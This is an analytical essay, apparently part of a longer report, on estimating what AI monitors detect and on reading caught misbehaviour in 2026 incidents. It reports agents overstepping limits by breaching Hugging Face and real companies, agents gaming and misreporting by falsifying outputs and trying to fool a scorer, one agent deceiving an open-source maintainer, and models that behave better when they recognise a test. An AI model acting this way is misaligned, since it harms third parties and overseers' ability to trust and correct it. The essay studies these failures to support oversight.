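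The rate d can also change after the company has measured it. According to CNA, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

### Why rare misbehaviour makes false alarms expensive

Suppose a monitor checks a million work sessions, catches 40 percent of real attempts at something forbidden, and raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of harmless sessions. The table shows what happens as real attempts become rarer.

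| Sessions with a real attempt | Real attempts caught | False alarms | False alarms per real catch | Chance that an alarm is real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 4,000 | 990 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 400 | 999 | 2.5 | 29% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 25 | 3.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4 | 1,000 | 250 | 0.4% |

The number of false alarms barely changes from row to row, because nearly all sessions in every row are harmless. If an engineer needs half an hour to clear each false alarm, the company in the last row spends 500 hours clearing them to find four real attempts.

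These rates are per session, while f in the break-even formula is the chance of a false alarm about a model, which can be much higher over many sessions. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per session, the monitor has a 63 percent chance of flagging an innocent model at least once in 1,000 sessions. To keep f at 0.001 over that many sessions, as in the running example, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in a million per session. Longer observation also raises d, since a model that makes three attempts gives the monitor three chances to catch it, but the gain is small if the model rarely misbehaves.

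Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) faced false alarms on this scale when they searched the social network X for real-world signs of scheming in *Scheming in the wild*. Between October 2025 and March 2026 they collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI alongside a word for scheming or a shocked reaction, and that included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model, told to keep anything borderline, passed 183,420 of these. A stronger model, told to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, then scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.

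If those 895 were the only genuine reports in the collection, the first filter had a false-alarm rate of about 5.4 percent. Even at that rate, it produced about 204 false alarms for every genuine report. These figures are rough because the second model could be wrong too, and nobody knows how many genuine reports the first filter discarded.

A company can use the same two stages by running a low-compute monitor on everything and a more careful check on whatever it flags. In the third row of the table, a second check that kept 90 percent of the real alarms and dismissed 99 percent of the false ones would leave 36 real alarms and 10 false ones. This works only if the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

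### What public reports add

After merging posts about the same event, Shaffer Shane and colleagues had 698 incidents, none of them catastrophic. They call these "scheming-related", a broader category than scheming because it includes models that disobeyed openly. Most of the evidence was moderate, with 516 incidents receiving the minimum score of 5, one an 8 and none a 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent offered code to a widely used software project and, when the maintainer rejected it, published a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

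Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. Incidents as a share of those posts went from 0.21 to 0.61 percent, so more discussion of scheming can't explain the whole rise.

A change in reporting might still explain part of the increase. The number of incidents people report depends on how much they use AI, how often it misbehaves, and how often someone who notices posts convincing evidence. Dividing by the number of relevant posts corrects for the overall amount of discussion, but not for a change in how people document what they see. If users became three times as likely to post a screenshot when an agent ignored them, the share would roughly triple without any change in the models. Developers also released several new agents and tools for running them during those months, so more people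 may have been giving AI work in which disobedience has visible results. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention all these explanations and do not claim to separate them.

They also expect substantial under-reporting, because companies keep transcripts confidential and some users don't recognise scheming when they see it. Most importantly, nobody knows in how many conversations a model could have schemed but didn't, so we can't use the study to estimate how likely models are to be misaligned or how often scheming is detected.

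The data are more useful for the subtraction in d, because they show what users already catch without the developer's monitor, such as deleted files, ignored commands to stop and false claims to have finished a task. A new monitor that caught only these would add less than its raw score suggests. Deceptions that worked are missing from the data, and a monitor could add most by catching them.

### An early forecast of clear proof

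Because there is so little data on d, a forecast is worth considering. In *How will we update about scheming?* (January 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated that if scheming was a serious problem, there was a 55 percent chance that people would get clear proof of it before very powerful AI arrived. This was one AI safety researcher's judgement, made well before the incidents of 2026. It covered proof from any source, so it is not an estimate of d for a single safeguard, which would get credit only for proof that nobody else would have found.

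The forecast suggests how much a lack of proof should reassure people. Greenblatt also put the chance that the first AIs able to replace top human experts would be scheming at about 25 percent. His two estimates have slightly different conditions, so combining them gives only a rough idea. If scheming AIs produced clear proof 55 percent of the time and honest ones never did, reaching that point without proof would lower the probability of scheming from 25 percent to 13 percent. That is a substantial fall, but the remaining risk is still far more than enough to justify a cheap safeguard.

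Credences can change without any observation of misbehaviour. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* describes a drop in the estimated probability of scheming, from about 25 to about 15 percent, for the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold. The drop came from arguments about how training shapes reasoning models. A company interpreting its monitor's silence should therefore try more than one starting credence.

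### The credence after n quiet periods

Let s be the chance that the monitor catches a misaligned model in any one period, such as a month. If the model makes one attempt at misbehaviour in half of all months, and the monitor catches 40 percent of attempts, s is 20 percent. If the periods are independent, the chance that the model goes n periods without being caught is (1−s)ⁿ. Leaving false alarms aside, the monitor never flags a model that is not misaligned.

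Before the monitoring starts, the probability that the model is misaligned and will stay quiet is p(1−s)ⁿ. The probability that it is not misaligned, and so will stay quiet, is 1−p. The credence after n quiet periods is the first of these as a share of their sum:

p(1−s)ⁿ / [p(1−s)ⁿ + 1 − p]

With p at 10 percent and s at 20 percent, ten quiet periods give 0.0107/0.9107, or 1.2 percent. Silence looks like powerful evidence.

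That result assumes that every misaligned model eventually gives the monitor something to catch. Suppose instead that a share h of misaligned models never act while someone is watching. These models pass every period with certainty, so the chance that a misaligned model stays quiet becomes h + (1−h)(1−s)ⁿ. With h at one half, the credence after ten quiet periods is 5.8 percent. As n grows, the second term disappears and the credence approaches a floor:

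p·h / (p·h + 1 − p)

Here the floor is 0.05/0.95, or 5.3 percent. No amount of further silence can push the credence below it.

| Quiet periods | Every misaligned model acts | Half never act while watched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 5.3% |

The two columns could lead a company to opposite decisions. Suppose it plans to switch the monitor off once its credence falls below 0.95 percent, the break-even in the running example. If it relies on the middle column, it will do so after eleven or twelve quiet periods. If the right-hand column is correct, it should never switch the monitor off on the basis of silence, and the misaligned models that remain are mostly ones that would start misbehaving once the monitor was gone.

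The longer the monitor catches nothing, the lower the company's estimate of d, its average chance per period of catching a misaligned model, should also be. If half of misaligned models never act while watched and the monitor has a 20 percent chance per period of catching any of the others, d starts at 10 percent. After ten periods without a catch, about 90 percent of the misaligned models that could still be present are ones that never act while watched, and d has fallen to about 2 percent.

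If there is an even chance that the monitor has a blind spot covering everything a misaligned model would do, h is again one half and the floor is again 5.3 percent. But a model working in a blind spot may already be doing harm, unlike one that holds back while watched. Staged attempts can reveal some blind spots, so they are a better use of money than another month of monitoring without a detection.

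### Why deterred and aligned models look alike

A model that is merely deterred from misbehaving and one that is aligned are equally likely to produce no detected misbehaviour, so silence, however long, doesn't change the odds between them. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) explains why this matters most for scheming models, which may cooperate while people are monitoring them and pursue their own aims when the risk of detection is low. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares such a model to a stock trader who breaks the law and hides it so well that he seems as law-abiding as an honest colleague, and more effective.

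Telling the two apart requires a situation in which they would behave differently, and the obvious one is when the model has no sign that anyone is watching. In a joint study that came close to this, OpenAI and Apollo trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about rules against covert behaviour before acting. Covert actions, meaning deliberate withholding or distortion of relevant information, fell from 13 to 0.4 percent of test runs for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

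Part of that improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that covert actions became more common when researchers removed signs of test awareness from a model's written reasoning, and less common when they added them. This is direct evidence that the appearance of a test can reduce misbehaviour, which makes an h of zero hard to defend. It doesn't show how much of the improvement was genuine, and covert actions in a test are very different from sabotage.

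More recent models seem to recognise tests more often. In May 2026, Apollo Research reported on its *Scheming research* page that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. According to thezvi's account of the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. When a model recognises a test, a clean result is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Months of ordinary use with no detected misbehaviour are better evidence, unless the model also assumes it is being watched then.

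### Reading a developer's report of silence

A developer that states in a published risk report that it has found no evidence of sabotage is reporting silence. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence that deployed frontier models could suddenly begin significantly harmful scheming, and added that awareness of testing might have confounded its results. To turn such a statement into a probability of misbehaviour, a reader needs to know how much of the models' activity the company examined, for how long, and how likely its monitors were to catch an attempt. Without those figures, "no evidence" is compatible with either column of the table.

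Some findings of this kind are also relative. In July 2026 Apollo did not find evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison. This gives little reassurance to a reader who was worried about those earlier models.

A developer could also argue that tests would reveal scheming before a model was deployed. Balesni and colleagues treat this as a supporting argument in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm. In 2024, they considered the science too immature to make alignment a core argument, and said that developers had yet to satisfy many of the assumptions these arguments require.

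Outsiders learn of a catch only if the developer publishes it. If the chance of a catch is 20 percent per period and the developer discloses half of its catches, an outsider's s, the chance of hearing about a catch, is 10 percent. Ten periods without bad news then lower an outsider's credence in misbehaviour from 10 to 3.7 percent, while the developer's falls to 1.2 percent. If some developers would never disclose a catch, the outsider's credence also can't fall below a certain level, however long the silence lasts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* narrowed the gap between outsiders and developers but didn't close it. The participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they monitored those models, but they decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

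### The outside assessments at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to work there for four months. They will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the controls on them.

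Apollo Research will test four claims from OpenAI's post, as quoted by thezvi: that "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use," that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo had argued in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published six weeks earlier, that developers must be able to make essentially these claims to continue safely.

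The claim about internal use is an inference from silence, so its strength depends on the claim about detectable reasoning. If subversive reasoning would usually go unnoticed, a clean record of internal use is very weak evidence. The claims about training and tests concern how likely the model is to be misaligned or to attempt subversion, so they could support a low credence even if the records of internal use were poor.

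The strength of a clean finding also depends on how much the assessors see. Suppose they examine 10 percent of the records of internal use and would recognise 80 percent of the subversion attempts in them. Each attempt then has an 8 percent chance of being found. Suppose also that they start with a 10 percent credence that the model is misaligned. If a misaligned model would have made one attempt, a clean finding lowers that credence only to 9.3 percent. If it would have made twenty, the credence falls to about 2 percent. A search like this can reassure people about frequent subversion, but it gives little reassurance about a patient model, which might try only once.

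Recognising 80 percent may also be optimistic. In an earlier investigation at OpenAI, outside researchers had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Greenblatt, who took part, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

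The main objection to the November assessments is that OpenAI controls access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, under the November terms, Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, and may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported a complaint by Apollo's head of research that OpenAI was treating the work as covering "one part of one model's training". If that is right, Apollo may be able to examine so little of OpenAI's internal use that a clean finding would barely change anyone's beliefs.

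The publication terms are better than these limits suggest. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can also name the questions it could not assess, so readers can lower s to account for them. With an ordinary "no evidence" statement, readers have to guess what was not assessed.

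The other assessments concern the quality of the monitoring more than the record of internal use. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR will look for misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors may have missed in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

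METR could use its search to estimate how often the monitors catch misbehaviour, because it also has access to the monitoring records for the same run. If METR independently found 20 incidents and OpenAI's monitors had already flagged 8 of them, that would suggest the monitors catch about 40 percent of the incidents that a search like METR's can find. The rate across all incidents would probably be lower, since the incidents that are hardest for METR to find are likely to be hard for the monitors as well.

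## Deciding what a caught attempt shows about the model

A monitor can correctly identify what a model did without establishing whether the model is misaligned. An engineer who sees in the log that a model sent a file to an outside machine knows that it broke a rule, but not why. Depending on the reason, the company's credence that the model is misaligned should change a lot or hardly at all.

In the running example, an alarm had a likelihood ratio of 400, based on a detection rate of 40 percent and a false-alarm rate, f, of 0.1 percent. But f has to count every model that sets off the alarm without being misaligned, including one that really did send the file, perhaps because its instructions were badly worded. If one in ten models that aren't misaligned would send the file, f is 10 percent and the ratio is only 4.

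Suppose the company's credence before the catch is 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. (Unsourced figures in this section are invented for illustration.) A ratio of 4 turns those odds into 4 to 19, a credence of 17 percent, and a ratio of 50 turns them into 50 to 19, or 72 percent. Both are above the running example's action threshold of 6.7 percent, so the company should take the model off the network either way. A response worthwhile only above 50 percent, such as withdrawing a product that thousands of businesses rely on, would need a ratio of more than 19.

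### Rival explanations for the same act

At least five explanations could lie behind a forbidden act:

- Scheming: the model is hiding unintended aims from its overseers.
- Rule-breaking in pursuit of an assigned task: the model is trying to do what someone asked, by means it has no permission to use.
- Misreading of instructions: the model takes the act to be allowed.
- Belief that the situation is a test: the model treats real people and systems as part of an exercise.
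- A faulty test environment: someone left open a connection that should have been closed, or set a task with no legitimate solution.

A caught attempt can have several explanations at once. A faulty environment can mislead a model about whether it is in a test, and an impossible task can push it into breaking rules.

The credence p covers serious misalignment whether or not the model hides it, so it includes more than scheming. A model that would break into another company's servers to finish a benchmark counts as seriously misaligned even if it has no further aim, but a model that misread an ambiguous sentence does not. A separate credence in scheming is useful because catching a model can make it nearly certain that it will break serious rules while barely changing the probability that it is scheming.

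### Findings that move the ratio

After a catch, investigators can look for behavior that is more likely in a misaligned model than in a confused one. The table starts from the 17 percent credence in misalignment that follows a catch with a ratio of 4. Its second and third columns give the share of caught models that would show each finding.

| Finding | Misaligned models | Other models | Credence if found | Credence if looked for and not found |
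| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model hid the act from its overseers | 50% | 4% | 72% | 10% |
| It continued after learning that the target was real | 80% | 20% | 46% | 5% |
| It did the same when the setting changed | 70% | 10% | 60% | 7% |

Concealment has the highest ratio, 12.5, because a model that believes it is following instructions has little reason to hide anything from the people who gave them. Multiplying this by the original 4 gives the ratio of 50 in the earlier example. Persistence is less telling, since a model with only a mild tendency to cut corners may also persist. Recurrence mainly tests whether the environment caused the attempt, because a fault in one test shouldn't affect the model in another.

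Failing to find these things is also evidence. If the model stopped as soon as it learned that the target was real, the company's credence returns to its initial 5 percent. This holds only if the investigators would probably have found the evidence had it existed.

Multiplying all three ratios would give a credence of almost 99 percent but would count some evidence twice. A model that hides an act from its overseers usually also understands that the act is real and forbidden, so also finding persistence adds little evidence.

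### Three sets of incidents in 2026

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started an experiment with tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness, so many of the agents had an impossible task by accident.

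OpenAI later let two METR staff members and a Redwood Research scientist investigate on its premises for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they reached Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

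In July, one of the first accounts, in Fortune (2026), reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the benchmark, and that OpenAI saw no malicious intent. A month later, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed to be looking more for information about how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden data without using the specified weakness. They had also wrongly concluded from a paper about the benchmark that the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated. They were looking for other agents' records on Hugging Face that might show them how to fool it.

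Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping their peers. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30.

Under both readings, rule-breaking in pursuit of a task is a likelier explanation than scheming, but the August finding is more worrying. Stealing an answer spoils one score, whereas an agent that tries to fool the scorer is working against people's ability to check what it has done, and the same habit could spoil other checks. The counts are tentative because the investigators had AI agents classify the motives and did not have time to check the classifications in detail. The classifying agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them.

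OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. The review found three breaches of real organisations across six runs. In each run, the model had to find hidden data on a fictional company's network. The prompt said the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything, so these breaches might have stayed unknown without the review.

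Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Among runs in which a Claude model came across a real target, the rate of attacks could be far higher, but Anthropic does not report how many such runs there were.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had allowed internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3 percent). The percentages are rough, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left behind accounts and materials that later agents found and used.

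In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

### Whom the agents deceived

The AISI case involves the most elaborate deception of the three. When someone challenged the malicious code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. According to Scientific American, AISI called the case the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

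The agent tried to deceive the maintainer, though, not the AISI staff running the test. This shows that a model will deceive people when that helps it finish a task, which is bad in itself. But it is weaker evidence of scheming than hiding the same conduct from AISI's staff would have been, because they were the agent's overseers. The 12.5 in the table would be much too high for this attempt.

The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify. At least 20 percent of the agents whose records Wijk and colleagues examined expressed interest in tampering with those records. In at least 96 of about 1,300 records, agents falsified the output of some of their own commands. All the falsifications that the investigators noticed were small tests, and in the written reasoning they saw about tampering, the target was always the automatic scorer. The agents also often reasoned about getting past automated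 security checks, but they rarely reasoned about how to avoid detection by people, and that reasoning was weak.

Such tampering targets a scorer rather than a person, but developers use scorers because people cannot read everything, and a false record would mislead an engineer just as well. It should therefore count as stronger evidence of scheming than ordinary cheating, but weaker evidence than a plan to deceive the engineers. The investigators also warned that their search could have missed stronger examples. OpenAI's earlier experiment, which penalized models for expressing an intention to cheat, showed that models' written reasoning is imperfect evidence in any case.

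None of the agents told a human what was going on, though the search found between three and six that considered it. Some of these wrote that reporting wasn't their task, and others wrote that they had no way to report, though they didn't look for one. This silence is not concealment, and a model that nobody had trained to report other agents might well stay silent without any hidden aim. Still, a developer can't count on one copy of a model to report another.

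### What they did once the target was real

In Anthropic's review, three models met signs that their targets were real, and each reacted differently.

Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning but did not stop.

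Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early on, it had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it was in a simulation after all and never returned to the question. Part of its reasoning was that the system clocks showed the year as 2026, which was correct.

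An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the compromised machine was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic describes the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks. This description is persuasive for the internal research model, which acted on a false statement in its prompt and stopped when the evidence contradicted that statement, although later than Anthropic would have liked.

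The description fits Opus 4.7 less well. Anthropic writes that models that recognised a real system and continued did so because they assumed the system was part of the challenge. But its more detailed account describes Opus 4.7 reasoning that way in only two of the four runs. Mythos 5 is in between, since it concluded that it was in a simulation, but on poor evidence and after noticing what would follow if it was wrong. A belief that a model reaches by discounting warning signs should excuse less than one it took from its prompt. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 fell short whatever it believed.

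Only the most recent of the three models stopped, and the evidence that it would do so again is that single run. Anthropic mentions the pattern of newer models behaving better but cautions against relying on it, because these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

The agents' belief that they were in a test explains little of the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent decided that its task was meant to include hacking Hugging Face, and many agents wrote that it was out of scope. One agent declined to take part, and another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen access. More typically, an agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These agents did not misread the task, so rule-breaking is by far the most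 likely explanation.

For its own case, AISI reports a mixed picture and cannot yet tell when, or whether, the agent took its actions to be real.

### Whether it happened again elsewhere

A faulty environment contributed to every one of these incidents. To find out how much, investigators can repair the fault, run the model again and see whether the behaviour returns.

AISI's runs come closest to this. In a number of them, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. But in some others, agents took unsanctioned action even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI also ran five other models 44 times in total, and none took any unsanctioned action. At Mythos 5's rate, one would expect about nine of those runs to contain some. The environment therefore can't be the whole explanation, though the other five models may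 have been less capable of such actions.

OpenAI traced the behaviour back to May, when an agent with a spreadsheet task could not open the linked files because it had no internet access, and tried to break into an internal service to get them. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database file left a note asking other agents to upload it. Neither task involved hacking, so a hacking benchmark can't be what first produced the behaviour. But both agents lacked something they needed, as did many of the agents in July. The incidents show that the behaviour recurs across tasks on different subjects, but they are weaker evidence of what these models do when a task is possible.

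Two models appear in more than one organisation's tests. Mythos 5 published malicious code in an evaluation run by Anthropic's partner and tried to do so again in AISI's. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face and in one of AISI's ten runs. A single badly built test is therefore unlikely to explain the behaviour, especially for Mythos 5. But in all these evaluations, testers asked a model to attack something, with the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity switched off, so the results don't show how often the same models would do such things in ordinary office work.

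Better evidence would come from running the same models on solvable tasks, with a clear statement of which systems are off limits, and then on work unrelated to hacking. Anthropic thinks such a statement would probably have kept its models off the internet altogether, and it could easily test this. According to The Decoder, METR has urged developers to keep systematic logs of such incidents and, for the most serious ones, to investigate what motives drove the behaviour and how training produced them. Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' motives in the July attack, but the scope they had agreed with OpenAI left out how the behaviour arose in training. They also could not run the main model themselves.

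### The sceptical case, and a reply

Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits to their animals too readily, relied on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. They see the same risks in the study of scheming. The best-known correction came from one of the ape researchers, Herbert Terrace, who had taught signs to a chimpanzee named Nim. When he reviewed the video recordings, he found that much of Nim's apparent conversation repeated or followed prompts from his teachers.

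Much of this applies to the incidents of 2026. Agents that call themselves a "collective" and describe a sacrifice as altruistic may be reproducing the language of human teams in their training data, though their words invite readers to imagine a secret society. The most striking quotations come from an enormous amount of text. The impossible tasks acted like the teachers' prompts, steering agents towards the conduct that later caused alarm. No one has yet run the control conditions that would separate the explanations. A sceptic can reasonably give any one of these incidents a likelihood ratio for scheming of 2 or 3, which would raise a credence of 5 percent to about 10 or 14 percent.

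The argument is much weaker against the broader claim of misalignment. Whether Nim had language depended on what produced his signs, but Hugging Face suffered a breach regardless of what produced the agents' messages. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) avoids the question of hidden aims by calling such conduct "genie behavior". An investigator of the July attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot", even though the investigation had found little sign of any plan against the humans in charge.

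Motives still matter, because the losses L and G lie in the future and the motive is the best guide to where they will occur. A model that breaks rules to finish tasks is most dangerous when its tasks are hard and its permissions are broad, while a scheming model is most dangerous when nobody is watching, even if the task is easy. A company that guarded against only one of these could remain exposed to the other.

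### Why one catch is evidence about many models

A developer that catches one AI agent misbehaving learns a good deal about thousands of others, whereas an employer who catches one person stealing learns little about the other staff. Every copy of a model has the same weights, and most differences between copies come from their tasks and what they have read. In the July attack, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase joined in, so the attack was not the work of one rogue copy.

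For the same reason, the likelihood ratio should count an attack by 700 agents roughly once, not as 700 independent pieces of evidence. If an impossible task and a message board full of accomplices would lead one copy of a merely overzealous model to join, they would lead most copies to join. The number of attackers still affects the size of the loss, because the agents together did things that Wijk and colleagues doubt any one of them could have done alone.

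Related models also share causes, though fewer, because developers often reuse training data, tasks and methods from one model to the next. According to OpenAI's report, the research model behind most of the attack was trained while agents already had an unintended message board and internet access. Training may have rewarded the conduct that appeared in July, and if so, any other model trained in that period deserves suspicion.

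A catch can also raise the credence that a related model is misaligned, even if nobody has caught that model doing anything. Suppose a catch raises the credence that one model is misaligned to 72 percent. Suppose also that there is a 60 percent chance that the two models share the relevant training, so that either both are misaligned or neither is. Otherwise, the related model has a 5 percent chance of being misaligned, independent of the caught model. The credence that the related model is misaligned should then be 0.6 × 72 + 0.4 × 5, or about 45 percent.

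This raises the value of detection, because the response benefit G can include losses averted across every copy, sibling and successor if the developer acts on the shared cause. If the developer only shuts down the copy it caught, G is close to zero, because the next copy will do the same in the same circumstances.

### Different explanations call for different responses

Investigating a caught attempt can change the response, because a remedy for one explanation may do nothing for another.

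| Explanation | Suitable response | Risk if the explanation is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty test environment | Repair the test and run it again | The same model misbehaves at the next fault |
| Misreading of instructions | State the limits clearly and check that the behaviour stops | A model that understood the limits ignores the new wording too |
| Belief that it was a test | Train the model to stop when a target might be real | A model that knew the target was real carries on as before |
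| Rule-breaking to finish a task | Stop rewarding it in training, and narrow the model's permissions | A scheming model learns to behave well only where someone checks |
| Scheming | Withdraw the model, review its past work and examine its siblings | The developer gives up a useful model that needed only a small correction |

Retraining needs the most care of these responses. It is the obvious remedy for a model that cuts corners, but in a scheming model it could remove the visible signs and leave the aims in place, and the developer would then have lost its best evidence. This is a good reason to look for concealment before retraining and to keep an unaltered copy of the model for study.

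Whatever explains the attempt, it makes sense to close any open connection and suspend the model's access to the outside world. These steps take little effort and prevent further harm while investigators work. More demanding remedies can wait for stronger evidence of the explanation that would justify them, unless the possible loss is so large that waiting would do more harm than acting in error.

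The label a developer chooses therefore has practical consequences. Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failure. OpenAI concluded that its incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to *OpenAI*, a CyberScoop story on the technical report. The facts differed, and both descriptions may be fair. But a faulty test is usually far cheaper to fix than a misaligned model, so a developer that investigates itself has a financial reason to conclude that the test was at fault.

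## Estimating whether the developer would act on the evidence

A developer can interpret a caught attempt correctly and still change nothing. The company that catches the attempt has the most influence over the response probability r and the response benefit G. It can stop a run within minutes, but it is also harmed by the delay.

### Decisions an alarm could change

The table lists the decisions an alarm might change, and what to credit to the alarm in each case.

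| Decision | Why it might have happened anyway | What to credit to the alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop the run | The run was about to finish | Harm the run would have done in the time left |
| Restrict the model's use | A test of its capabilities already called for limits | Limits beyond those |
| Withhold a release | The model was late, weak or too expensive to run | The extra delay |
| Retrain the model | Developers retrain models routinely | Training aimed at the behaviour they caught |
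| Investigate | A victim or a journalist would have forced an inquiry | The earlier start, and whatever outsiders would have missed |
| Resume | Almost every pause ends | A later date or stricter conditions |

Suppose a developer would pause training in 60 percent of cases after an alarm, and in 20 percent of the same cases without one. Then r is the difference, 0.4. (Unsourced figures in this section are invented for illustration.) Since r already excludes the benefit and cost of pauses that would have happened anyway, the developer shouldn't subtract them from G as well.

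It is often hard to know what a developer would have done if it had not caught a model misbehaving. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI cited the attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. The evidence about Astra came from testing its capabilities, not from catching it doing anything forbidden. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards. Some of the slowdown would therefore have happened without the catch.

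### Pauses and restarts in 2026

The table lists the main responses in order. It relies on the developers' own accounts in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and the OpenAI reports quoted by thezvi and in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). In the table, a training environment is a simulated task from which a model learns.

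| Evidence | Decision | Duration | Condition for resuming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February: a Claude model in training showed signs of gaming its rewards | Anthropic threw away part of the training | Three days of training lost | Changes to the training environments |
| April: flawed environments were outpacing Anthropic's checks | Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments | About a month | New certification for every repaired environment |
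| By July: an OpenAI model broke its restrictions during internal use | OpenAI paused access to the model | Until new safeguards were ready | New tests, further training and live monitoring |
| 19–20 July: OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and paused some training | Two weeks for training; until 28 August for one large run | Stricter isolation, monitoring and alignment requirements |
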